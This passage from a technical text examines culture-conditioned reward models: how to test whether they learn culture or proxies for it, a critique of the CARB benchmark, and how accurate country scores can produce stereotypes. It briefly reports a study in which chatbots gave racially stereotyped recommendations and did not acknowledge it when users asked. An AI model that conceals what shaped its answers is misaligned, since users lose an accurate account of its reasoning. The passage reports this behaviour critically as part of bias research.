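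More raters would settle it, but SCPO's weight takes no account of how many people agree. Say 20 Chileans judge the same pair and 18 choose the answer that the global model gives 5%. Their choices get a weight of $0.05/0.95 = 0.053$ each, and the two who side with the global model count in full. Weighted training, if it fitted this pair perfectly, would predict that

$$\frac{18 \times 0.053}{18 \times 0.053 + 2} = 32\%$$

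of Chileans prefer the answer. It would still rank the pair the wrong way round, and with 1,800 out of 2,000 the prediction would be the same. Partial pooling with $k = 9$ gives $0.69 \times 0.9 + 0.31 \times 0.05 = 64\%$ for 20 raters and 86% for 200.

Adding the filter makes things worse on shared pairs, because it removes the ratings from the two raters who agreed with the global model. If only two of the 20 had disagreed with the model, the filter would remove the other 18 ratings and leave only the minority's choice for that pair in the training data.

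This problem is hard to see in PRISM because each rater writes their own prompts. Oh and colleagues report accuracy separately on the test pairs that the global model got wrong. They treat high accuracy on these pairs as a sign of bias, since a model could achieve it by favoring divergent opinions. With SCPO, the tuned small model got 28.7% of these pairs right, compared with 27.4% for plain fine-tuning. Together with the overall accuracies, these figures imply that out of every 100 test pairs, SCPO corrected about 12 of the global model's mistakes and made about 7 new ones, while plain fine-tuning corrected about 11 and made about 8. PRISM doesn't show how many of those corrections reflect Chilean or Mexican preferences and how many any careful reader would have made.

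A developer could have five or more people in a country judge each pair in a small set of shared prompts. The raters' agreement with one another shows whether a departure from the global model is a mistake, and partial pooling can then weight the departure according to the number of raters. SCPO's rule is more useful where every pair has a single rater, as a way to limit the damage from careless ratings, but it still needs to be tested against plain fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps the model near the global one.

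## Testing whether the model has learned culture or a stand-in for it

A reward model with country labels can predict Chilean raters' preferences better than a global model without having learned anything about Chilean taste. The Chileans in the data may have asked about different topics, seen answers from different AI systems, or joined through a website whose members like short replies. Test accuracy rises in each case, but the gain may not carry over to other Chileans or other topics.

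### Features that can pass for culture

| Stand-in | How it gets mixed up with country | Test | Result that would show a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response language | Each country's raters see answers in one language | Translate the answer and score it again under the same prompt | Translation moves the score more than a change of cultural content does |
| Cultural names | Preferred answers mention the country more often | Replace "the Chinese" with "people" and leave the rest | The score falls sharply |
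| Length and tone | Some countries' raters like shorter or warmer answers | Train a small model on style features alone, with the same labels | The small model gains as much from the labels |
| Topic | Countries ask about different things | Test on prompts that all countries judged, then on topics left out of training | The gain disappears on shared prompts |
| AI system that wrote the answer | Countries saw different mixes of systems | Test on pairs whose two answers come from the same system | The gain disappears |
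| Recruitment channel | One website supplied all of a country's raters | Train on one channel, test on another in the same country | The correct label helps no more than another country's label |

An apparent difference between groups can come from the AI systems whose responses they rated. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that summarizes a set of preference pairs as written principles, then has a language model use them to predict the choices. One test compared two groups of PRISM raters, using 30 pairs in which one group preferred Mistral 7B to another model and 80 pairs in which the other group rejected Llama 2 7B. The principles drawn from each group's pairs predicted that group's choices well and the other's badly. Principles that only described how Mistral and Llama 2 write would have given the same result.

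PRISM's recruitment also differed by country. Kirk and colleagues matched the British and American samples to the census, but elsewhere they balanced only gender, where they could. Differences between British and Chilean raters may therefore partly reflect age. A developer can check for this by measuring accuracy separately for young and old, or religious and secular, raters within a country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends data on individual respondents because national percentages can't show whether a model that does well at the national level also does well within groups.

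Differences between base language models can also be mistaken for cultural differences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models and found that the values they favour differ significantly depending on the base model. If a developer builds a Japanese reward model from Qwen and a Chilean one from Llama, some of the difference between them comes from the base models.

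### Shuffled labels as a placebo

In a placebo test, the developer gives each rater a random country from the real list, keeps all of that rater's pairs under the same false label, and retrains with the same settings. A false label gives no information about a new rater, so any gain over the global model must come from something else, such as extra weights or random variation between training runs. If real labels were no more useful than shuffled ones, a model trained on them would beat all of 19 shuffled versions one time in twenty.

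Shuffling country labels across all raters breaks their link to culture, but also their link to stand-ins such as prompt topic. If Americans ask more often about abortion, for example, the real labels help predict topic and the shuffled ones don't. A model trained on the real labels can then outperform one trained on shuffled labels by learning about topics, not culture. Shuffling only among raters who judged the same prompts, or who were recruited through the same channel, avoids this problem. If all of a country's raters came through one channel, no shuffle can separate the effect of country from that of channel.

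A model that reads its label as text can be tested without retraining by replacing "The user lives in Chile" with a placebo such as "The user lives at number 14". Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of control on four language models in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*. They added cultural and non-cultural cues to prompts from two culturally sensitive data sets and two supposedly neutral ones, a knowledge exam and a set of ethics questions. Every model's answers except GPT-4's varied significantly with both kinds of cue on both kinds of data. In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues add that the neutral sets contain a fair number of culturally sensitive questions, which makes those sets a weaker control.

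The size of the change in scores is a poor way to compare a real label with a placebo, though. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that some placebo text changed GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings more than demographic descriptions did, but only the demographic changes had a consistent pattern across attributes. For a reward model, the better test is whether a real country label moves the scores towards the ratings of people from that country and a placebo doesn't.

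### Swapped and reworded labels

Swapping needs no retraining either. Let $L_c(c')$ be the average loss on country $c$'s raters when the model receives the label $c'$. The own-label advantage over $C$ countries is

$$A = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\left[\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} L_c(c') \;-\; L_c(c)\right]$$

In the two-country example, where 70% prefer the formal answer in A and 30% in B, the loss is 0.61 with the right label and 0.95 with the wrong one, so the advantage $A$ is 0.34. A model that ignores its label has an advantage of zero. A developer can also measure how much accuracy drops when the labels are swapped, but at a between-country share of 0.1 even a perfect model would lose only about 10 points. Auditors also swap identities to look for unfair treatment, but this test measures only whether predictions get worse.

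Suh and colleagues found that errors grew as the label got further from the true group, and a developer can look for the same pattern among countries. A model that predicts Chileans' preferences almost as well with the label "Argentina" but much worse with "Japan" has probably learned something about the region. A model that does equally badly with every wrong label may only have memorized how each country's raters behaved in the training data.

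The swap can also be reversed to guess the country from a rater's choices. In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury argue that when a model writes answers for a described group, poor results may reflect prompt wording or the difficulty of the writing task rather than bias. They use inverse prompting, which asks the model to recognize the group instead. For a reward model, this means computing the loss on a new rater's choices under every country's label and guessing the country with the lowest loss. If the guesses are no better than chance, the labels do not distinguish real raters from different countries.

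A model can react to a prompt's wording rather than to the country it names, so wording needs its own check. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five open models on 15 demographic groups and found that the way a prompt introduces a persona significantly changes how the models portray the group. An interview-style format helped reduce stereotyping. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) therefore runs all 23 of its models under two templates, one of them an interview in which the rater states their own background. It also compares the models' predictions without demographic information to the real ratings of every group. This baseline shows which group a model resembles by default, and would keep a developer from crediting a "United States" label for an American lean that the model already had.

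### Shared prompts and held-out topics

On a shared prompt, raters from all countries choose among the same answers, so topic, length and AI system can't differ between countries. Some of Community Alignment's shared prompts have only about two raters per country, too few to give a reliable majority for each country, so the developer should score the model on individual choices and pool them across prompts.

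Holding out topics as well as raters is a stricter test. The developer sorts prompts into topics, removes several topics from training, and tests the model on new raters' preferences in those topics. Oh and colleagues tested on new raters, but the same topics can appear in training and testing. Their results therefore can't show whether a Mexican reward model trained on questions about work would be any better on questions about funerals.

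A failure to transfer across topics is hard to interpret, because even a good model may fail if a country's preferences depend on the topic. Such a failure limits the claim to the topics in the training data. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) measures how the values expressed in PRISM shift from topic to topic within each country, compared with an average in which every topic counts equally. Equal weighting is worth copying because it stops a country's score from depending on which subjects its raters happened to raise.

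Researchers at Stanford ran an extreme version of the held-out test. They asked whether a model trained on one country's ratings of neutral conversations would take on that country's opinions about unrelated matters, an effect they call subliminal preference transfer. They used only the PRISM conversations with no set topic, leaving out those on values and controversies, and drew about 600 preference pairs per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for each country, then compared each copy's answers on GlobalOpinionQA with opinion in all four countries.

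The four copies showed no reliable transfer. All of them were closest to American and British opinion, with a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1, and further from Chilean and Mexican opinion, at 0.70 to 0.72. The American and British copies matched their own country about 0.02 better than the average of the other three, while the Chilean copy did 0.033 worse and the Mexican copy 0.016 worse. The confidence intervals for all four differences included zero.

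Those comparisons also mix up differences between copies with differences between countries, because every copy matched American opinion more easily. Comparing the copies on the same country is a fairer test. The British copy matched Chilean opinion better than the Chilean copy did, by 0.0024. That difference is too small to matter in practice, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the training had transferred.

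The researchers then tested whether style revealed the training country. They had the American and British copies answer 30 neutral prompts and measured 22 features of the text, such as length and punctuation. The overall divergence between the two sets was 0.147, but much of this could be chance. With about 145 texts per model sorted into 50 bins, two samples from the same model would diverge by roughly 0.1 if the texts spread over most of the bins. Three features differed reliably, all by small amounts. The American copy used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. A classifier given all 22 features identified the country 52.7% of the time, ranging from 46% to 61% across test splits, which is no better than guessing.

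The experiment is small, and the researchers describe it as ongoing. The training signal may have been too weak to shift the model's existing opinions, and the experiment studied a policy, which is less direct than studying a reward model. Still, a developer who has only ratings of everyday requests shouldn't assume that a country label trained on those ratings will help with religion or politics.

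### A baseline that sees only style

Let $\phi(y)$ be a list of style features of an answer, such as its length, the number of list items, the share of hedging words and whether it opens with a greeting. Each country gets its own weights $w_c$ on these features:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(w_c^\top(\phi(y_1) - \phi(y_2))\big)$$

The developer fits the style model twice, once with separate weights for each country and once with one set of weights for everyone, then compares the gain from country labels with the gain in the full reward model. If labels add 3 points of accuracy to the full model and 2.5 to the style model, the full model has mostly learned which format each country's raters like.

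A preference for short answers among Chilean raters can be real and worth serving. But PRISM's raters read answers in English, and people may prefer short answers just because they are reading in a second language. A reward model that learned this preference would also score shorter answers higher for Chileans reading Spanish, where that reason no longer applies.

### What CARB measures

The best-known test of reward models on cultural material is the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB), which Zhang and colleagues published with their Think-as-Locals model. It has 8,576 test sets, each with a question, one right answer and three wrong ones, so a model that guesses at random would score about 25%.

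| Domain | Test sets | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2,080 | Guides to national customs and a collection of cultural facts |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey |
| Safety | 2,000 | Data sets of toxic text |
| Language | 2,000 | Idioms |

CARB's ten "cultures" are ten languages, which stand for 14 national cultures. English covers American and British culture, Spanish covers Spanish and Mexican, and Arabic covers Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian. Because every culture has exactly one language, CARB can't show whether a model responds to the culture or to the language.

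The highest average on CARB was 76.5%, from Qwen3 235B used as a generative reward model, followed by GPT-4.1 at 75.9%. The best classifier-based model, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter one, reached 73.0%. Generative models took seven of the top ten places, but they had instructions to look for cultural awareness, while the classifier-based models ran with their default settings. In English, by contrast, a classifier-based model led with 77.5%, and Qwen3 scored 71.5%. The best score was 85.3% in German but 70.4% in Arabic. Values were the hardest domain, and safety, where most scores were near 80%, was the easiest. Values may be hardest partly because the questions come from an opinion survey on which people in the same country disagree, yet CARB accepts only one answer.

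To build CARB, Zhang and colleagues had strong language models write the right answers using a reference from the matching culture. For the wrong answers, they gave a wider pool of 24 models a reference from another culture, such as American or Mexican material for a question about China. An overview in the paper lists unsteered answers for the safety and language questions, so this probably applies mainly to the other two domains. CARB therefore tests whether a reward model can recognize an answer that agrees with a reference on local customs or opinion, not whether it can predict which of two acceptable answers local people would prefer.

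This construction also lets a model score well using some of the stand-ins for culture. Right answers come from the stronger writers, so a model that favors good prose in general would have an advantage. A model could also reject an answer in Chinese about Mexican customs without seeing the question. A developer can test for both by scoring the answers without the questions, since any accuracy well above 25% would come from clues in the answers. Zhang and colleagues ruled out length as a clue, because right and wrong answers have similar lengths.

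The human check was weaker than the main text suggests, which reports over 80% agreement among three annotators on 200 sets per culture. The appendix gives 81.1% for whether the wrong answers are wrong but 72.5% for whether the right answers are culturally appropriate. The annotators were students who worked from source documents and back-translations. *CARE*, by Guo, Naous and colleagues, used a more direct method, in which native annotators rated 31,700 real answers to 3,490 culture-specific questions. These ratings are still judgments of fit, but they come from members of the culture.

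### Editing the culture and leaving the wording

Zhang and colleagues also tested what moves a reward model's score. They took 100 commonsense questions each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and edited the right answer in four ways:

- changing the cultural content but keeping the country's name,
- removing the country's name,
- translating the answer into another language,
- rephrasing it with the same meaning.

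In one example, the answer describes Chinese people as valuing collectivism and close family ties. The content edit changes these values to individualism and personal space. Another edit removes the group's name by replacing "the Chinese" with "people". If a model has learned culture, its score should change a lot after the content edit and little after the others.

Of five classifier-based models, only the best reacted more to changes in content than to surface edits. The other four did the opposite. Among five generative models, the two strongest, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, passed this test and the other three failed. Training with Think-as-Locals made a generative model react more to content and less to surface changes.

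The experiment is well designed but has some weaknesses. For the classifier-based models, it reports the absolute size of the change, so a model that scored the false answer higher would also look sensitive. The content edit replaces many more words than removing a name does, although the rephrasing control partly accounts for this. Generative models are scored by the probability that they would write the answer themselves, and this score had a rank correlation of only 0.53 to 0.71 with the verdicts the models gave when prompted for one. A lower score for a Spanish reply to a Chinese prompt is also reasonable in most conversations, as Zhang and colleagues partly concede. Finally, a model can pass the example by learning that Chinese people are collectivist, which is as much a stereotype as a fact.

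A developer can make the test stricter by changing only the word that expresses the custom, such as "now" to "later" in "open the gift now", and reporting whether the reward rises or falls. Local people should confirm that the edit makes the answer worse.

### The same answer in ten languages

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues kept each prompt in its own language, translated the answer into all ten, and compared the scores. With $\Delta$ as the gap between the score of the translated answer and that of the original, the consistency is

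$$e^{-k|\Delta|}$$

where $k$ sets how quickly it falls. It equals 1 when translation changes nothing. All five classifier-based models had a language bias. The best, which is built on a Qwen model, was most consistent for Chinese prompts, and the next two leaned towards English. Zhang and colleagues suspect the mix of languages in pretraining.

The measure is flawed for comparing models because it depends on the scale of their scores. Halving all of a model's scores leaves its choices unchanged, but with $k = 1$ a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and the consistency rises from 0.37 to 0.61. Dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores would fix this.

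### Does a high CARB score lead to a better policy?

Zhang and colleagues had 20 reward models pick among 16 answers from four policies on three multilingual cultural benchmarks. The rank correlation between the reward models' CARB scores and the quality of the answers they picked ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 over the 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, with an average of 0.66. For M-RewardBench, the translated test of general ability, the average was 0.27.

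They then trained a policy with GRPO against each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, and M-RewardBench scores less than 10%. The M-RewardBench figure depends on a single entry that looks like a copying error. The table lists one reward model at 31% on M-RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing, under a name that already appears in another row. For BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge, M-RewardBench explains 2% of the variation with that entry and 35% without it. CARB, at 68%, still predicts better, but by less than the paper claims.

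All three benchmarks test cultural knowledge, so the link shows that a reward model which recognizes cultural facts helps a policy state them. The benchmarks don't measure whether users in those countries would prefer the resulting answers.

In another training run, with Qwen2.5 7B as the reward model, both the training reward and the reward on test prompts fell after about 100 steps, while the policy's outputs grew more random. Unstable training seems a likelier explanation than reward hacking, the one Zhang and colleagues give, because a policy that exploits its reward model should increase the training reward.

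### The least that would justify the claim

To say that a reward model captures cultural preference, a developer should have these results, all from raters who supplied no training data:

1. On shared prompts, the model with country labels has a lower loss than a global model and than versions trained on shuffled labels.
2. The own-label advantage is positive and stays positive when the developer rewords the label.
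3. Country labels add more to the full model than to the style-only baseline.
4. The gain holds in at least one country where the test raters came through a different channel from the training raters. The United States is the easiest place to try this, since both PRISM and Community Alignment recruited there.
5. When an edit reverses a custom, the score moves in the direction that people from the country say it should.

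If the model fails on the held-out topics, the developer can claim only that it works on the topics it trained on. CARB is a useful check on norms but can't replace any of the five tests. With about 30 raters per country, the first two results will be reliable only as averages over many countries, so the developer shouldn't use them to advertise a model of Chilean preferences, for example. A model that passes everything except the style comparison has learned which style of answer each country's raters prefer. That is enough for choosing between a list and a paragraph but not for judging advice about a funeral.

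## Finding and limiting stereotypes

A reward model can pass all these tests and still lead to stereotyped answers. Suppose it has correctly learned that most raters in a country prefer formal replies. A policy that maximizes its scores will write formally to everyone there, including people who dislike formal replies.

### How an accurate score produces uniform answers

Suppose 60% of a country's users prefer answer X to some question and 40% prefer answer Y. The Bradley-Terry gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ in favour of X. Best-of-N therefore returns X every time, so the 40% who prefer Y never get it.

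Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. If the penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with weight $\beta$, the best policy writes each answer with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the starting policy writes X and Y equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy writes X 60% of the time, which matches the country's split. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it writes X 98% of the time.

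A developer could also have the policy choose at random, writing X to 60% of users and Y to the rest. This gives $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of users the answer they prefer, compared with 60% if the policy always gives the majority's answer. With a majority share of $p$, random choice lowers the share of users who get their preferred answer by $(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is 8 points here and at most 12.5 points, when $p$ is 75%. But users in the minority get their preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never.

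How good that trade is depends on whether the same people are always in the minority. Suppose a model always gives the majority's answer to 20 questions that each split people 60–40, so its average accuracy is 60%. If people's views on the questions are unrelated, each person gets the answer they prefer on about 12 of the 20. If the same people are in the minority every time, as members of a small religion might be, 60% of people get the answer they prefer on all 20 and 40% on none.

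Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found the same conflict between accuracy and variety in survey data. Language models predicted 10,000 answers by people in 12 countries to six World Values Survey questions, from a description of each person about 60 words long. To measure variety, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions for each country and question by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers, and 0 means everyone in that country gets the same prediction for that question.

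| Predictor | Accuracy | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to the question across all 12 countries | 52.6% | 0 |
| Most common answer in the person's country | 63.2% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with no instruction training | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| The same model after supervised instruction training (Tulu 3) | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO and further training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

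Predicting that everyone would give their country's most common answer beat every model, although this method's score is slightly inflated because Ziaei calculated the common answers from the same data.

A developer who tries to teach a model a country's distribution of answers can easily teach it to give only the most common one. In one training run, Ziaei rewarded a small Qwen model for each answer according to the share of people in the country who gave it. If 60% of people choose X and 40% choose Y, the reward is 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y, so the model gets the most reward by always writing X. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but variety fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

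The loss of variety also differed between countries. Before instruction training, Llama's answers were as varied for Western countries as for the others. Afterwards the ratio was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the rest. The model trained on survey answers had a ratio of 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria. The Qwen models had little or no gap, so the inequality depends on the base model.

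Some loss is unavoidable when a model makes one best guess per person. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser given the same descriptions would keep about 0.31. The values for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were even lower. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of always taking the most likely answer changed only 3.7% of this model's predictions.

### Scores that react to a mention of identity

A reward model can also favour an identity that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of answers. They trained a Llama 2 7B reward model on posts from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In 98.8% of cases, it preferred an answer that began with "I am a woman." to the same answer without it. When they added the sentence only to the worse of two answers,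 the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 61%.

Which identity statements the models favoured depended on their training data. Models trained on Reddit posts favoured "I am a woman" over "I am a man" and "I am black" over "I am white". Models trained on Anthropic's data, where machines wrote the answers, mostly preferred no identity statement, and favoured "white" over "black". The base models' preferences were quite different before this training and similar after it, so the preference data is probably the main source.

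In these tests the statement describes whoever is giving the advice, and a legal answer from someone who mentions their own situation may seem more credible. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the user's identity instead. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's race or gender, such as a white person and a Black person each asking how to save money. They kept pairs where the identity should make no difference, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and had a Skywork reward model score each answer under both prompts. The table covers only answers with no racial or gendered words to swap, so the text was identical under both prompts.

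| Prompts compared | Average score difference | For answers written to the white or male user | For answers written to the Black or female user |
|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Male minus female | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The same answer scored higher under the white prompt 69% of the time and under the male prompt 74% of the time. Most of this difference does not affect the policy, because GRPO cancels out a bonus of about 0.24 that every answer gets under the white prompt.

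The last two columns differ, though, and that difference doesn't cancel. Changing the prompt from Black to white raises answers written to white users by $0.331 - 0.153 = 0.18$ relative to answers written to Black users. GRPO therefore rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to race, on requests where race is irrelevant. For gender the shift is 0.29. (Demir and colleagues report half of each figure, about 0.09 and 0.15, as the bonus an answer gets under its own prompt.)

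A score gap of 0.18 would change a 50–50 choice only to 54–46, while the label in the two-country example changed the gap by 1.7. But GRPO divides scores by their spread among the sampled answers, so a small gap has more influence when the answers otherwise score similarly.

Demir and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model with GRPO against this reward model. Its answers became more helpful, but the differences between paired answers grew. Three language models acting as judges gave it lower marks for giving equal advice, making equal assumptions about the user's ability, keeping an equal tone and avoiding unrequested comments about identity. The judges' agreement on these prompts was only 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between training methods may not be real.

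Both papers cover only race and gender. A developer can run the same check on country labels by scoring the same set of answers under each label and seeing whether the score gaps between answers change on requests such as arithmetic or spelling.

### Flattened groups and caricatures

When a reward model has few ratings from a country, it relies on what its base language model associates with that country. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared how language models portray groups of people with how those people describe themselves. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Participants answered open questions, for example about immigration, either as themselves or as they imagined someone from another group would. Four models from 2023 answered in the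 role of each group.

When asked what life is like for a group, the models often sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. Of 24 comparisons per group (four models on six measures), this happened in 23 for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision, and 16 for non-binary people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson explain that web text rarely records who wrote it, so text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders.

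The models' answers were also less varied than people's. GPT-4's 100 answers for each group tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When its temperature was raised, it produced gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

The result is less alarming for reward models because the outsider effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic, which is closer to scoring answers than writing an opinion is. The argument about web text also doesn't apply to training data that records each rater's group, as a culture-conditioned reward model's data does. Those ratings can correct an outsider's view of a country, but they can't stop the policy from giving everyone there the same answer.

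Caricature combines flattening with exaggeration. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed two measures of it. As *Shachi* (2025) summarizes them, one tests whether a simulated person is distinguishable from the model's default persona, and the other measures how strongly the simulation amplifies features linked to the persona and topic. GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalized groups were especially prone to caricature, as were simulations on general, uncontroversial topics.

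A similar check for a reward model compares predicted and real differences between countries. In the two-country example, the real difference is 40 points. A model that predicts 90% and 10% doubles that difference to 80 points, even though it predicts the majority correctly in both countries.

Naming a country in the prompt can also shift a model's average answer too little while making its answers too similar. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that role-play prompts only partly recovered national values, and that the models' answers varied much less than those of real respondents.

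### Should scores change with identity at all?

Researchers who worry about bias usually want a reward model that ignores identity. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of every training pair, put randomly chosen identity statements in front of the answers, and kept the original human choice. The resulting model relied much less on the statements, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on racial statements also somewhat reduced the effect of gendered ones.

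Their method assumes that the added statements don't change what people prefer. Culture-conditioned reward models assume the opposite. If a developer attached random country labels to pairs without changing the choices, the model would learn to ignore country, even where raters from different countries disagree.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that ignoring groups is often a mistake. They examined 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as bias. Their own tests include questions where the groups do differ. For example, a shop in the United States that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. Four prompts other researchers had designed to reduce bias nearly always made the models worse at these questions. With these prompts, some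 models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it.

Adapting recommendations to a user's identity can look like good service or like prejudice. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations to American users, whether they stated their race or only hinted at it. When users asked, the chatbots did not acknowledge that race had influenced the recommendations.

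Neither side holds the extreme position. Wang, Phan and colleagues pair their questions about real differences with as many where groups should get the same treatment. Demir and colleagues sort requests into three classes:

- identity should not matter (cooking instructions),
- identity changes the correct answer (a list of notable female filmmakers),
- either approach is reasonable (advice before a blind date).

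The remedies apply only to requests where identity should not matter. In a run with mixed data, answers that should depend on identity stayed about as good as before, but the strongest remedy reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions that require treating groups differently.

The main disagreement is over who sorts the requests and how to handle doubtful cases. Demir and colleagues had a language model assign the classes under a policy developed with experts, and they acknowledge that people could contest its choices. With country labels, many requests would fall in the class where either approach is reasonable. It seems safest to ignore the label for those requests until local raters show that it should matter.

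A generative reward model could first identify a difference between groups and then decide what follows from it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to equal treatment because they have to do both at once. Prompting ten models to take these steps in order improved their results on four benchmarks.

### Asking the people the label describes

Ratings on shared prompts can show whether a label's effect is useful adaptation or a stereotype. The developer finds the pairs of responses where a country's majority disagrees with the worldwide majority, and the pairs where adding the country label reverses the model's ranking. Two measures adapted from Wang, Phan and colleagues then give the share of real disagreements that the model predicts and the share of the model's reversals that match a real disagreement.

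Suppose 50 of 500 response pairs have a real preference reversal, and the culture label reverses the model's ranking on 60 pairs, including 30 of those 50. The model finds 60% of the real reversals, but half of the reversals it predicts are wrong. Local readers should check the 30 wrong ones for stereotypes. A model could do badly on this test even if its overall accuracy improved.

Raters have to come from the country itself, since the PACT experiment suggests that outsiders agree with one another about a country more than its own people do. They also have to include its minorities. Suppose a country is 85% majority group and 15% minority, and its people blindly compare an answer chosen with the country label to one chosen without it. If 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority prefer the answer chosen with the label, 64% of the country prefers it overall, and the label appears to work.

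A representative sample of 150 raters would include only about 22 from the minority, so the 95% interval around their 30% would extend about 19 percentage points either side. With 100 minority raters, it would extend 9 points either side. The developer should therefore recruit extra raters from minorities and report their results separately. If a minority clearly prefers the unlabelled answer, the product should ask users which they want instead of inferring it from their country.

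### When the majority's preference is hostile

A majority may also prefer answers that demean a minority. If 60% of a country's raters choose a joke that insults an ethnic group, a policy that maximizes the country's score will tell the joke to everyone, including members of that group. A more accurate country score makes this problem worse. As with the Pell Grant answers, preference pairs don't record how much more the joke hurts some people than it amuses others.

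Ziaei's data include a survey question on whether a man is justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The average answer was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o and the model trained on survey answers both predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents. That is a poor prediction of Kenyan opinion, but 1 is the only acceptable position for an assistant to take with a user in any country.

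Proportional sampling would be harmful here because it would sometimes give users the answer that the violence is justified. Always giving the most common answer overall, which is 1, would suppress that hostile view. A developer can keep an accurate estimate of opinion for research without training the policy on it.

Limits on such content therefore have to come from outside the preference data. They don't have to ignore the country, though, because some insults are recognizable only locally. If $s_0$ is a safety score without the label and $s_c$ the score with it, and higher means safer, the developer can use

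$$s = \min(s_0, s_c)$$

With this rule, the label can only make the standard stricter. Local knowledge can be used to flag slurs that the general model misses, but any slur the general model catches stays flagged, even if it is tolerated locally.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies four remedies to the country where 60% prefer X and 40% prefer Y. The row on finer groups assumes that some known trait divides the country into two equal halves, and that 80% of one half and 40% of the other prefer X. The row on user choice assumes that 30% of those who prefer X and 30% of those who prefer Y pick an answer, and that everyone else gets X. The last row assumes that 60% of people worldwide prefer Y.

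| Approach | Users who get what they prefer | Minority who do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer for everyone | 60% | 0% | The same people may lose every time |
| Random choice in proportion | 52% | 40% | Hostile views appear in proportion too |
| Majority's answer in each half | 70% | 75% | Few ratings per group, and a new stereotype for each |
| Both answers offered | 72% | 30% | Most people never choose |
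| Strict limit on the label's effect | 40% | 100% | It blocks real differences as well as false ones |

Finer groups do well in the table only because the trait that defines them predicts the preference, which age, gender and education usually don't. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that country produced the largest differences between groups among the demographic variables it compared. Developers could use finer labels only for questions on which groups disagree. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) ranks survey questions by how much the most common answer varies between groups.

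Sampling from a predicted distribution also lowers accuracy in practice. When Ziaei had GPT-4o predict a distribution for the question about wife-beating and sampled from it, the answers became varied again, but accuracy fell by 12 points. Another attempt to restore variety used an untuned model for 5% of predictions. This raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62, but the untuned model was right only 39% of the time, so some of the added variety probably came from errors.

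User correction is the only remedy that adds information about the person. Wang, Phan and colleagues give the example of Google Translate, which leaves the choice to the user by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should tell users when their identity has shaped a recommendation. A product could show the assumed country and let the user change or delete it, which would also help migrants and travellers.

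A limit on the label works directly on the scores. Let $d(y) = r(x,y,c) - r(x,y,0)$ be the label's effect on an answer, where 0 stands for "country unknown", and let $\bar d$ be the average effect over the candidate answers. The limited score is

$$r_{\text{final}}(x,y,c) = r(x,y,0) + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(d(y) - \bar d,\; -\tfrac{\kappa}{2},\; \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\right)$$

where clip cuts off values outside the range, so the label can't change the gap between two answers by more than $\kappa$. In the last row of the table, the gap in favour of X is −0.41 without the label and +0.41 with it. A limit of 0.5 still lets X win, by 0.09. A limit of 0.3 leaves Y ahead by 0.11.

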